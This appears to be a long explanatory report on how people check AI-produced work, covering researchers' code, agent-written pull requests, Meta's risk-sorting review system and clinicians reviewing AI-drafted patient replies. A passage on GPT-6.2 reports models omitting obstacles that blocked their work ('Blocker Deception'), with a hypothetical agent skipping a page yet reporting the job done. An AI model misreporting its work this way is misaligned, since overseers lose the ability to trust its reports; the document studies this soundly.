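Participants also rated whether AI had made various mental activities take more or less effort. Evaluating quality took less effort with AI in 55% of the ratings and more in 16%. Understanding and organising ideas took more effort in only 5%. Checking therefore seems to be one of the harder parts of the work to save effort on. But effort is different from tedium, and Lee and colleagues noticed that some people confused putting less effort into the task with thinking less critically about it.

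### How researchers check AI output

In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty adapted Lee and colleagues' questions for scientists who write code. They analysed 527 descriptions of a single task from 2025, most by people at American universities. Of the 506 clear enough to classify, 53% mentioned running the code and 19% mentioned reading it. Only about 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned asking another person to review the code.

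Checking varied with the kind of task:

| Task | Descriptions | Running the code was the only check | More than one kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing errors in code | 88 | 35% | 38% |
| Preparing data | 121 | 21% | About half |
| Statistical analysis | 55 | 13% | 51% |
| Mathematical or scientific computing | 59 | 12% | 58% |

The scientists seem to have checked mathematical work more thoroughly than bug fixes. That may be because the mathematics was more interesting or more important, but running the code is also a more natural test of a bug fix, since it shows whether the error message has gone. It doesn't show whether the fix has changed something else. O'Brien and colleagues couldn't tell whether people were fixing typos or changing the scientific assumptions in their code.

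Overconfidence doesn't easily explain the lighter checks on bug fixes, because people who described fixing errors rated their ability to evaluate the AI's output lower than the others did (3.9 out of 5, compared with 4.2). But each scientist described only one task, so the people who fixed errors may have differed in other ways from those who did mathematics.

Scientists also checked charts lightly. One called formatting a figure "menial", and another said of AI-generated plots, "I probably accept it immediately". O'Brien and colleagues think a quick look may be the right check for a cosmetic change, because any mistake is visible. A mistake in preparing the data is more likely to stay hidden when the code runs without errors.

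One respondent read less of a piece of code the longer they worked on it: "the more complicated it gets, the less I read it". This runs against the claim that checking slips first on tedious, low-stakes work, since difficulty and fatigue could weaken checking on demanding work while simple work still gets a proper reading.

The scientists' confidence in their evaluations was almost unrelated to the number of checks they reported, and more closely related to their confidence in the AI tool. They may have partly relied on trust instead of checking, although those who wrote short answers may also have left out some of their checks.

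Other researchers limit the risk by choosing what to delegate. Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, asked 15 researchers to think aloud as they used AI tools to explore the academic literature. Ten of them used AI only for low-stakes tasks and kept the central scholarly judgements for themselves. Someone who works this way may check very little of the AI's output and still protect their most important work. That protection would not show up in a measure of checking alone.

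Eight of the 15 also repeatedly did the tedious work of checking details such as names, publication years and citations by hand. Some had seen AI tools invent references, which could damage a researcher's reputation. The participants also knew that Gautam and colleagues were watching, which may have made them more careful than usual.

People in another study seemed less cautious about literature reviews. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026), 63 people, mostly students and researchers, spent about 15 minutes with an AI tool that helps produce such reviews and requires users to approve its work at several stages. Afterwards, they rated their trust in its summaries and reports without further human checking. On a scale from 1 to 5, 22 people chose 4 or 5, 22 chose 3, and 19 chose 1 or 2.

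This is a case of high trust in tedious work with fairly high stakes, since later research may build on a literature review's mistakes. However, participants were only stating an attitude after a short trial, and they had no real review at stake. Requiring approval at each stage gives people a chance to check, but Islam and colleagues worry that many may click through without checking.

### Losing practice

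Lee and colleagues accept that critical thinking may be unnecessary on low-stakes tasks, but they argue that saving it for important ones is risky. People who don't practise on ordinary work may lose the ability to think critically and lack it when an error would be serious. If that is right, skipping a check that seems unnecessary does harm that can't be seen in any single set of meeting minutes.

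The argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work leaves people to handle the exceptions but deprives them of the practice they need to do it well. Lee and colleagues also cite Winfred Arthur and colleagues' 1998 review of research on skill decay. The review supports the general point that skills fade without practice, but it long predates today's AI systems and can't show that skipping trivial checks makes people worse at important ones.

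Some of Anthropic's staff also worried that they might lose the coding skills needed to supervise Claude if it did most of the coding. One engineer used to learn how a system worked by reading documents and code that turned out to be unnecessary for the problem at hand, but did much less of this now that Claude went straight to the answer. Others were unconcerned, including one who admitted that their skills were declining but thought they could recover them if necessary. These are self-reports, and Anthropic didn't test whether anyone had become worse at finding errors.

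The engineers worried about losing practice at doing the work. That could happen even to someone who read every line Claude wrote, so more checking might not prevent it. Some occasionally solved a problem by hand to stay sharp, even when they knew Claude could do it. Lee and colleagues are concerned with practice at critical thinking, which a person could get by checking minor output more often.

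That helps only if practice on minor work carries over to important work, and it may not carry over very far. In Becker and colleagues' search experiments, practice at finding one letter didn't help people find another, and reading minutes for wrong dates probably does little to prepare a lawyer to spot an invented court case. The argument is more convincing when the minor and important work are of the same kind, such as routine and critical changes to one program. A programmer who reads the routine changes learns how the program works, and will need that knowledge to judge a critical one.

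A direct test would assign some people to check their minor AI output and others to skip it, then compare how many planted errors each group found in important work after several months. Neither of the 2025 surveys followed people over time in this way. Without such a test, loss of practice is a plausible but unproven reason to check some low-stakes work, particularly for people still learning the job.

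## Code review: documentation and maintenance changes written by AI

Software projects keep records of how changes are checked, whereas surveys depend on what people remember about their checking and are willing to admit. For thousands of public projects, anyone can look up what an AI agent proposed, who commented and whether the change was accepted. The records cover both dull work, such as updating instructions, and more demanding work, such as building new features, so researchers can compare the two outside the laboratory.

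### How a change gets into a program

On GitHub, a website where many projects keep their code, a person or an AI agent proposes a change to a program by opening a pull request. The request shows every line the change would remove or add and describes its purpose. Automatic tests usually run on the changed program. Reviewers can comment on particular lines, ask for revisions or approve the request. A maintainer, who has authority over the project, then merges the change into the main program or closes the request without merging it.

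Companies often add safeguards beyond review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers there release an approved change gradually and watch for trouble so that they can reverse it quickly. An error that the reviewer misses may still be noticed at this stage. Errors in documentation are less likely to be noticed, because a wrong sentence in a manual doesn't crash anything.

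Reviewers can approve a request without writing a word, so the public records don't show whether anyone read a request that has no comments.

### Comments on documentation and on new features

Much of the research uses AIDev, a public collection of pull requests written by AI agents. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) analysed 33,596 requests that five agents had sent to 2,807 fairly popular projects by 1 August 2025. It found that 90.6% of the requests had no review comments from people or software.

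Most of that figure comes from one agent, OpenAI's Codex, which wrote about 65% of the requests and received no comments on 98.2% of them. For the other four agents combined, the share without comments works out to about 77%. Some people may have read Codex's changes before opening the request, which GitHub would not show.

Depending on the agent, maintainers accepted 61% to 92% of documentation requests and 38% to 81% of requests to add a feature. Documentation had the higher acceptance rate for every agent. If this is because reviewers accept dull changes with little checking, they should also comment on them less. The table shows the average number of human comments per request.

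| Agent | Documentation | Routine maintenance | New features | Bug fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Cursor | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Claude Code | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Devin | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| GitHub Copilot | 1.85 | 0.79 | 1.67 | 1.04 |
| All five, same mix of agents | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The last row, which is not in the paper, adjusts every kind of task to the mix of agents found among the feature requests. Otherwise, a kind of task could seem to attract few comments just because Codex did a lot of it.

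Overall, people commented almost as often on documentation as on new features. They commented less on documentation when the agent was Codex, Cursor or Claude Code, and more when it was Devin or Copilot. Routine maintenance, such as updating version numbers, drew slightly fewer comments than features, and bug fixes drew the fewest. We would not expect this if reviewers paid least attention to dull, minor changes, because bug fixes usually take more thought than documentation and mistakes in them usually do more harm.

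Comments are a rough measure of attention, though. The comparison doesn't adjust for size, and a 400-line feature gives reviewers far more to discuss than a two-line correction to a manual. Documentation may also draw comments on wording from people who wouldn't comment on code. Long arguments over a few requests can raise an average even when the rest get no comments, and the Claude Code averages cover only 32 documentation requests and 14 maintenance requests. Nobody counted the errors in the requests, so the share that reviewers caught is unknown.

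### Why maintainers accept more documentation

The acceptance rates fit the claim better than the comments do, but documentation may be accepted more often because agents are better at it. Suppose 20% of documentation requests and 40% of feature requests are faulty. Reviewers who catch every fault will accept 80% of the documentation requests and 60% of the feature requests. Reviewers who catch half the faults in each will accept 90% and 80%. Documentation has the higher acceptance rate in both cases, even though the reviewers are equally careful with both kinds of work.

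Developers rate AI tools as more effective for writing documentation than for changing existing code. In the *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) from Sonar, which sells software that checks code, 74% of those who used AI tools to write documentation rated them very or extremely effective, compared with 42% for adding or updating functions in existing code. The documentation rating may be too high, because people who don't read documentation closely will find few faults in it.

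The ranking is the same on a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's reading. Rahman and colleagues used a classifier to judge whether the agents' commit messages, the short notes saved with each change, explained both what had changed and why. All five agents wrote a larger share of good messages for documentation than for features. For Codex, the shares were 65% and 19%. This is only indirect evidence, since a clear note can accompany a bad change.

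Maintainers also turn down features for reasons unrelated to errors. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 567 pull requests made with Claude Code between February and April 2025. When maintainers rejected one, it was mostly because of the project's circumstances, such as somebody having already found another solution or the pull request being too large. Few maintainers object to clearer instructions, but they may not want a new feature even when an agent has written it well.

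### What people change after an agent

Another way to look for checking is to see how people edit a page after an agent has written it. In *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?*, Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues (2026) searched the file histories for documentation requests from AIDev's more popular projects and found 119 files that a person had edited after an agent. For each file, they compared the number of lines the agent had added with the number the person then deleted.

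In 17 of the files, the person deleted more lines than the agent had added. In the other 102, an average of 86.8% of the added lines remained. These include 41 files (34.5% of the total) in which the person deleted nothing.

GitHub records a reworded line as one deletion and one addition, so a person who deleted nothing left all the existing text unchanged. That person may have read the whole page and found it correct before adding a paragraph, or may have added the paragraph without reading the rest. Where people did delete lines, the agent hadn't necessarily written them. The 119 files exclude those that nobody edited after the agent, which are the most likely to have gone unread.

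The study also has no baseline for text written by people. If people editing a colleague's page also delete nothing about a third of the time, the 34.5% has little to do with AI. A comparison with code would show whether people leave an agent's documentation alone more often than its code.

Watanabe and colleagues provide part of a baseline, but their figures combine all kinds of pull request. They matched each agent-assisted request with one that the same person had written for the same project without an agent. Maintainers merged 54.9% of the accepted agent-assisted requests without revision, compared with 58.5% of the others, so merging without revision was normal even for work done without an agent. When people did revise an agent-assisted request, the revisions involved documentation in 29% of cases, though some may only have updated a manual to match corrected code.

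Yamasaki and colleagues also found that 29% of the agents' "documentation" requests changed no documentation files, compared with 16.6% of people's. The table of comments uses labels from the same collection, so its documentation column probably includes a fair amount of code.

### Who reviews the agents' work

AI systems now do much of the reviewing as well as the writing. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined the same 33,596 requests in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* and found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. That share is well below the 90.6% figure, apparently because they counted more kinds of activity as review. They then compared agents' requests with people's in projects that had both.

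| | Written by agents (9,616) | Written by people (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| Some recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI (share of reviewed requests) | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| Reviewed only by people (share of reviewed requests) | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Reviewed by both (share of reviewed requests) | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| Any visible human involvement (share of all requests) | 30.1% | 30.8% |

AI systems were also the only reviewers for more than half of the reviewed requests that people had written, so the 57.6% is less alarming than it looks by itself. A person visibly took part in almost the same share of AI-written and human-written requests.

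The content of people's comments did differ, with instructions to an AI system, such as telling it to fix a failing test, making up about 26% of their comments on agents' requests and fewer than 2% on people's requests. Excluding instructions to AI systems and other software, Duma and colleagues' counts come to about 0.43 human comments per agent-written request and 0.74 per human-written one. That gap might mean people examine agents' work less closely, but someone who tells an agent to fix a particular line has presumably read it, and many of the remaining comments say little more than "thanks". The requests may also have differed in size and difficulty, and the comparison doesn't separate documentation from other work.

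Reviewers say they are more careful with AI code. For *Plausible Is Not Enough* (October 2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 people in 31 countries, asking matching questions about code written by people and code written mainly by AI. For AI code, 61% said they required more evidence before approving. To verify a complicated piece of logic, 65% would run or inspect tests for AI code, compared with 52% for human code, and 21% would rewrite part of it themselves, compared with 11%. If they couldn't verify something in the time they had, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

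These answers seem to conflict with the many requests that show no human review, but both could be accurate. The respondents were describing complicated logic and changes they were unsure about. The survey didn't ask about dull or minor changes, so respondents may check difficult code closely and everything else very little. Some came from a list of people who had written review comments in AIDev projects, which leaves out anyone who approves without commenting. Respondents may also have described how they would like to review rather than how they do.

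### More code than people can read

Reviewers may also leave changes unread because there are too many of them. Adams and colleagues report that the average size of a change at Meta, in lines of code, rose by 106% in a year. The number of changes per developer rose by 51%, and AI agents accounted for more than four-fifths of that increase. Together, these figures suggest that each developer was producing about three times as much code as a year earlier (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1), which would take roughly three times as long to review with the same care. Over the same period, the share of changes that reviewers got to within 24 hours fell, though the paper doesn't give the figures, and a late review can still be careful.

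In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani attributes most of the problem to volume. He cites a vendor's report in which pull requests merged with no review rose by 31.3%, and he argues that this happened because reviewers couldn't keep up, not because anyone decided on it. Teams with disciplined habits fared no better than others. Osmani points out that the companies that publish such figures sell products in this market.

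If volume is the main cause, checking should weaken on interesting code too. But reviewers who can't read everything still have to choose what to skip, and they could choose whatever is boring or low-stakes. To find out, researchers would have to compare what the same reviewers skip on busy and quiet days, which none of these studies did.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, November 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for software engineers. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if human reviewers look overwhelmed. Even so, 82% of respondents said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-written code before merging it.

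However, manual review can be fairly shallow. In the same survey, 58% said they understood the intent of AI-written code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, said that "people skim" because nobody could read all the AI-written code line by line.

Skimming is sensible if reviewers save their time for the changes that matter, but 68% of respondents said reviewers didn't consistently know which changes needed a closer look. Only 22% said their organisations tracked how many defects reached the finished product, so most of the others have little way to tell whether skimming does harm.

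Survey respondents disagreed about who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Nearly half (48%) named the person who had requested the change, and 14% named the person who had approved it. Two teammates who disagree about this could easily each assume that the other has checked the code.

### Are dull changes the safest to delegate?

Engineers say they give agents the duller jobs, and the records suggest that they do. Among the accepted pull requests that Watanabe and colleagues classified, 18.8% of the agent-assisted ones added or changed tests, compared with 4.5% of those the same people wrote unaided. For documentation, the shares were 22.1% and 14%.

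Many dull changes are quick to check. If an agent corrects a spelling mistake in 50 files, the reviewer sees the same two words 50 times. People may seem to spend little effort on such changes because they don't need to spend more.

Review may fail most on difficult code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* cites an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. Telling them that an AI system had written it made no detectable difference, but making the code more complex led them to accept more incorrect revisions. This second result is evidence against the claim that checking slips first on tedious work, although the experiment varied complexity rather than boredom.

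The argument is weaker for documentation than for spelling mistakes. A sentence such as "the program tries three times before giving up" is easy to read, but a reviewer has to find the relevant code to check whether it is true.

Code review also covers only what appears in the request. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests, the two new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Added instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls the problem "Blocker Deception".

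Suppose a developer asks an agent to update 40 pages of a manual. The agent can't open a file that one page depends on, so it skips that page and reports that the job is done. A reviewer who reads every line of the 39 changed pages will find nothing wrong, and only someone who counts them will notice that one is missing. Long, repetitive jobs leave plenty of room for such gaps, and few people want to count the pages. Two tests can't show how often this happens in ordinary use, but they are a reason to ask the agent for a list of everything it couldn't do.

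### Tests, AI reviewers and sorting by risk

If people can't or won't read every dull change, teams need another way to catch errors. Automated tests are the oldest method, and they suit mechanical maintenance well because deleting unused code or renaming a function shouldn't change how the program behaves.

Automated checks are much less useful for documentation than for code, because they can confirm that links work and examples run but not that an explanation is right. Even with code, passing the tests can be misleading, as it often was in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. An agent that has misunderstood a task may also write tests that contain the same misunderstanding. Reviewers seem aware of this. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 41% said tests of the risky behaviour were what usually convinced them to approve human-written code, but only 24% said so of AI-written code.

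AI reviewers can read both prose and code, and they don't get bored. But in the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on agents to review code that the same agents had written. Paul Nashawaty, an industry analyst whom Kerner interviewed, said he wouldn't let the agent that generated the code be the final validator. An agent that misread the task when writing the code could misread it again when reviewing it.

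An AI reviewer might also lead people to relax. Suppose a person finds 85% of errors when working alone and 66% when checking after an AI reviewer, the rates from the circuit-board experiment. Working alone, the person would let 15% of errors through. If an AI reviewer caught 80% of errors first, the person would miss about a third of the remaining 20%, so about 7% would get through. Even though the person has relaxed, fewer errors get through with the AI reviewer than without it, as long as it catches more than about 56% of them.

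When the AI reviewer never notices a certain kind of error, the person still checks less carefully, so 34% of those errors get through instead of 15%. Adding an AI reviewer could therefore reduce the total number of errors while letting through more of the kind that only a person would have spotted.

The third approach is to sort changes by risk and reserve human review for the risky ones. Meta's system, RADAR, puts each change through a series of checks. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code. A statistical model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident (a failure in a live product). An AI reviewer then reads the change and approves it only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and every part of the change falls into a safe category. Safe categories include documentation, comments, formatting, and the removal of unused code. A change that fails any check goes to a person.

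By May 2026, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put about 332,000 of them into Meta's code. These changes caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and engineers later reversed them at a third of the rate.

Meta chose the changes for RADAR because they were low-risk, so that result doesn't show that RADAR reviews as well as a person would. In one example from Adams and colleagues, the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. At that setting, a flagged change is about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, so the sorting alone could explain much of the gap. A fairer test would send a random half of the changes that qualify for RADAR to human reviewers. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign changes at random.

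Sorting by risk still has a clear advantage over leaving each reviewer to decide what to skim, because the company sets the rule in advance, based on how much harm a mistake could do, and tiredness or boredom doesn't change it. Meta also withdraws a job type's eligibility for approval by RADAR. To be eligible, a type of job done by Meta's maintenance agent needs a 60-day record with no incidents, few reversals and few rejections by people. This record is a low-effort substitute for the thorough audits required in Lijo's model, but it includes only the errors that somebody noticed.

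CodeRabbit does something similar with its own engineers. Gill told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes go out without human review. The company counts the defects each engineer introduces, and engineers who release risky changes without asking for a review must have a person check their work until their record improves.

Both schemes are weakest on documentation. If a manual gives the wrong setting, a user may lose an afternoon, but no product fails and engineers have no reason to reverse the change. The agent that wrote the page therefore keeps its clean record and goes on writing pages that nobody has to review. A person could estimate how many approved pages are wrong by checking a small random sample against the code, but that checking is about as dull as the work the company automated.

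## Doctors' replies to patients, drafted by AI

Wrong advice from a doctor can injure a patient, but much of the work of answering patients is routine. Patients write through a portal, a secure website linked to their medical records, to ask about refills, appointments, test results and symptoms. Biro and Ratwani, two researchers at the American hospital group MedStar Health, write in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare* that primary care physicians get almost 50 such messages a day. Kaur, Budko and colleagues (2025) add in *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI* that many messages are administrative or routine and that the growing volume contributes to burnout. If people neglect tedious checking only when little is at stake, we would expect them to check these replies carefully.

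### How a draft becomes a reply

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands, used AI to draft replies in 2024. Each message fell into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork. To get a draft, the record system sent GPT-4 the message, instructions for its category, and selected facts from the patient's chart, such as age, allergies and current medicines.

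The clinician saw the patient's message and the draft, and chose whether to start from the draft or a blank reply. The hospital required clinicians to review each draft, so the system didn't let anyone send one immediately. But a clinician could approve a draft without comparing it with the message or checking the parts of the chart that GPT-4 never received.

### Twenty physicians and four planted errors

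In April 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues published a simulation in *npj Digital Medicine* that tested how well physicians catch errors in such drafts. They gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages each, with AI-generated draft replies. The physicians edited the drafts as they saw fit and "sent" them to fictitious patients. Four drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a typo in a medication name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a failure to recognise diabetic ketoacidosis in a child.

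Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Only one physician corrected all four errors. Between seven and nine sent each faulty draft unchanged, so at least four edited each draft without adequately fixing the error. A hospital that treated every edited draft as checked would overlook these cases.

The ketoacidosis case shows how a reasonable-sounding reply can be dangerous. In this complication of diabetes, a shortage of insulin causes acids to build up in the blood, and the patient needs urgent treatment. It can cause vomiting and stomach pain, so it is easy to mistake for a stomach bug. The simulated message described a child with textbook signs of the condition, but the draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses. A physician who read only the draft might have found nothing false in it. To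 catch the error, the physician had to go back to the message, work out what might be wrong with the child, and notice that the draft left out the most dangerous possibility. Five physicians flagged the problem. In a real clinic, the other 15 replies could have led a family to wait at home, believing the child had a virus.

Physicians missed this error at least as often as the others, so the danger to the child did not make them more careful. They could tell the stakes were high only if they suspected an emergency, in which case they would have rejected the draft. Otherwise, it looked like a routine message about an upset stomach.

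After the task, 95% of the physicians said the drafts were helpful, 90% said they trusted them and 80% said the drafts reduced their mental workload. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* adds that 70% considered the drafts accurate and 75% considered them safe. Of the 20 physicians, 15 called the drafts safe and 19 sent at least one reply containing an error, so at least 14 did both.

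Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Errors appeared in 22% of the drafts, far more than the 2 to 5% typical of experiments on how people miss rare targets, and 18 messages gave vigilance little time to decline. Biro and Ratwani also mention functional fixedness, their term for the difficulty people have in thinking of less likely answers once they have been given an expected one. This fits the ketoacidosis case well, but not the typo.

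All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the simulation can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis if they had written their own replies. It also didn't compare dull messages with interesting ones.

### What clinicians do with drafts at work

In real clinics, most drafts go unused. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes three live trials in which clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. In the second trial, they used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also reports low adoption in real-world pilots and a near-universal need for edits.

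Use was higher in Groningen, where clinicians started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies. But in more than half of those they kept almost none of it, so drafts contributed much to only about a quarter of all replies. For that quarter, clinicians typically took 53 seconds between viewing the message and starting the reply, compared with 34 seconds when they started from a blank page. They then wrote the reply about 14 seconds faster, and the total time was about the same. The longer delay suggests that they were reading the drafts, although the circuit-board experiment showed that people can look at something without noticing what is wrong with it.

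Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a case where checking worked. A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI system's draft said the medication might require her to adjust her diet. Her physician deleted that and asked whether she could be pregnant. As in the ketoacidosis case, the draft gave a plausible explanation but left out an important one.

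This kind of gap seems to be common. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto et al., 2026), the research behind that article, compared AI drafts with replies by expert clinicians and found that AI systems were especially poor at asking patients questions. Without special adaptation, drafts from three small AI systems covered less than a third of what the clinicians had written. Two good doctors may answer the same message differently, so a mismatch isn't necessarily an error, but a clinician who receives a draft that leaves out so much has a good reason to start again.

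The best evidence on whether clinicians choose the right drafts comes from Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*. They took 1,570 messages from Stanford Health Care and had an AI system label the errors in the drafts.

| | Drafts | Labelled errors | Errors per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used by the clinician | 132 | 36 | 0.27 |
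| Discarded | 1,438 | 989 | 0.69 |

Only 36 of the 1,025 labelled errors were in drafts that clinicians used, and the clinicians may have corrected some of those before sending. Effective checking is one possible explanation. Another is that simple messages may lead to better drafts that clinicians are also more willing to use, in which case few errors would be in used drafts even if nobody read them closely. Some clinicians may also ignore every draft, regardless of quality.

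Chen and colleagues expected clinicians to avoid drafts with obvious flaws but overlook subtle ones. Incomplete answers and wrong names were less common in the drafts clinicians used, while a few subtler errors, such as failing to tell a patient when to seek further help, were slightly more common. The second finding is very weak because the largest increase was 1.1 percentage points, which among 132 drafts could come from one or two messages. The AI system's labels also matched a physician's exactly on only half of the 100 messages the physician reviewed.

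### Does low adoption hide missed errors?

The simulation probably overstates how many dangerous replies reach patients. Its physicians were there to review and edit the drafts, whereas clinicians at work can ignore a draft and write their own reply. Clinicians may also know the patient, and they have a real person to worry about. But fitting 50 messages between appointments is harder than handling 18 for a study, so clinicians at work could miss a larger share of the errors in the drafts they do use.

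The clinic figures don't rule this out, because they mostly record how often people used or edited drafts, not whether the final replies were right. In one study that Hu and colleagues reviewed, about 7% of GPT-4's drafts for 100 invented messages from cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death. At that rate, a clinic that received 1,000 messages would get about 70 dangerous drafts. If clinicians used a fifth of the drafts regardless of quality and missed two-thirds of the dangerous errors, as in the simulation, they would use 14 dangerous drafts and send about nine of them uncorrected. Ignoring drafts would keep 56 dangerous ones from patients, and checking would stop only about five more. If the clinicians used four-fifths of the drafts, they would send about 37 dangerous ones uncorrected.

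Clinicians may well come to use more of these drafts. In the trial where they used 17.5% of drafts, use reached 35.8% in a follow-up that included nurses. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated replies from two newer AI systems above the drafts from Epic, a widely used record system, and thought they would need less editing. The newer replies were mainly more complete and more empathetic, and differed less in correctness. More complete drafts should leave out fewer important points. But if clinicians now reject drafts mostly because they sound cold or don't answer the question, they could accept more of them before the medical advice improves much.

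Researchers could use the four message categories in Groningen to test the effect of stakes. Paperwork and medication questions reach the same clinicians through the same inbox, and both can be tedious, but an error about medication is usually more dangerous. Researchers could plant errors in draft replies to both and compare how many the clinicians catch. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues compared medical specialties instead. Kaur and colleagues note that hospitals have little guidance on which messages need less human attention.

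### Visit notes and missing information

AI systems also draft doctors' notes on appointments. A microphone records the conversation, software transcribes it, and a language model condenses the transcript into a note. The doctor is supposed to check the note before adding it to the patient's record.

Biro and Ratwani describe a one-day simulation in which pairs, each made up of a physician and a researcher playing the patient, read 11 scripts of real appointments aloud. Two AI systems drafted 44 notes from these readings. Researchers found 127 errors in 31 of the notes. The most common error was leaving out something the pair had discussed. The physicians took almost four and a half minutes to correct each note.

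*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on these systems, cites rates for both kinds of error. About 1.5% of the sentences in AI-written notes contained invented information, and the notes left out important content from about 3.5% of the sentences in the transcripts. Of the inventions, 44% were serious, meaning they could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 17% of the omissions. Serious inventions therefore affected about 0.6% of note sentences, and serious omissions about 0.6% of transcript sentences. A transcript usually has more sentences than the note, so serious omissions are probably more numerous.

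Omissions are also harder to notice. A doctor can react to a sentence that lists a drug the patient has never taken, but has to remember an omitted allergy without any prompt. Biro and Ratwani suggest that developers highlight critical parts of a draft, such as medication names, so that doctors verify them. That should help doctors catch wrong names but not missing ones. A checklist of what every note should contain would be more useful for omissions, though working through it for each patient would make checking more tedious.

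Doctors can't always check a note. In *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, most of the physicians interviewed described their approach as "trust but verify", but some admitted they probably trusted the system too much. One assumed it accurately recorded appointments in languages the physician didn't speak.

### The fall from 63.6% to 7.8%

O'Kane and colleagues also cite an encouraging finding that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% in notes made with speech recognition. An error counted as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note, and so affect the patient's care. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), the source of the finding, examined 217 notes that physicians at two American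 health care organisations had dictated in 2016, years before hospitals used language models to write notes. The software only had to turn dictation into text.

Two groups of people checked the text. Professional transcriptionists corrected it first, and then the physicians reviewed and signed it.

| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
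| Speech recognition alone | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists made most of the improvement, cutting significant errors by 91%, and the physicians then removed about half of the rest. The physicians' task was harder in one respect, because the remaining errors were ones a professional had missed. Like the students who inspected circuit boards after the robot, they were also checking work that somebody else had already checked, and errors had become rare.

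Some physicians seem to have signed their notes without reading them. Transcriptionists mark words they can't make out with a row of question marks and a blank for the physician to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes still contained these marks, and in three the missing word was clinically significant. The physicians might also have forgotten what they had said, since half of them took about a day or longer to sign.

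Correcting dictation is very monotonous, so the transcriptionists' results are good evidence that people can check tedious text well. But they had several advantages over a doctor checking an AI-written note. Checking was their job, and they could listen to the recording. The raw text had more than seven errors per hundred words, so they kept finding errors, and many were conspicuous, such as "cereal" for "serial". O'Kane and colleagues warn that a fluent note containing a serious error may get less scrutiny than a rough draft.

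The recording seems to have been especially useful for catching omissions. According to Zhou and colleagues' tables, missing words made up about a third of the software's errors. The transcriptionists reduced them by 94% and all other errors by 95%. A missing word often leaves an odd sentence, so it is easier to spot than a symptom missing from an AI-written note. Still, a person who can replay the conversation doesn't have to rely on memory to find what is missing. Doctors who use today's systems may not be able to replay it, since automatically deleting recordings is the preferred practice where appropriate, according to O'Kane and colleagues.

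## A newspaper supplement and a nonsense phrase: errors in text nobody read

A doctor's note has only a few readers, most of whom know the patient, while a newspaper or scientific journal has thousands. Two cases that drew wide attention in 2025 suggest that even text for this larger audience can be published without a careful read, though readers usually assume it got one. Newspapers recommended novels that don't exist, and a meaningless phrase turned up in about two dozen scientific papers.

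### Ten books that nobody wrote

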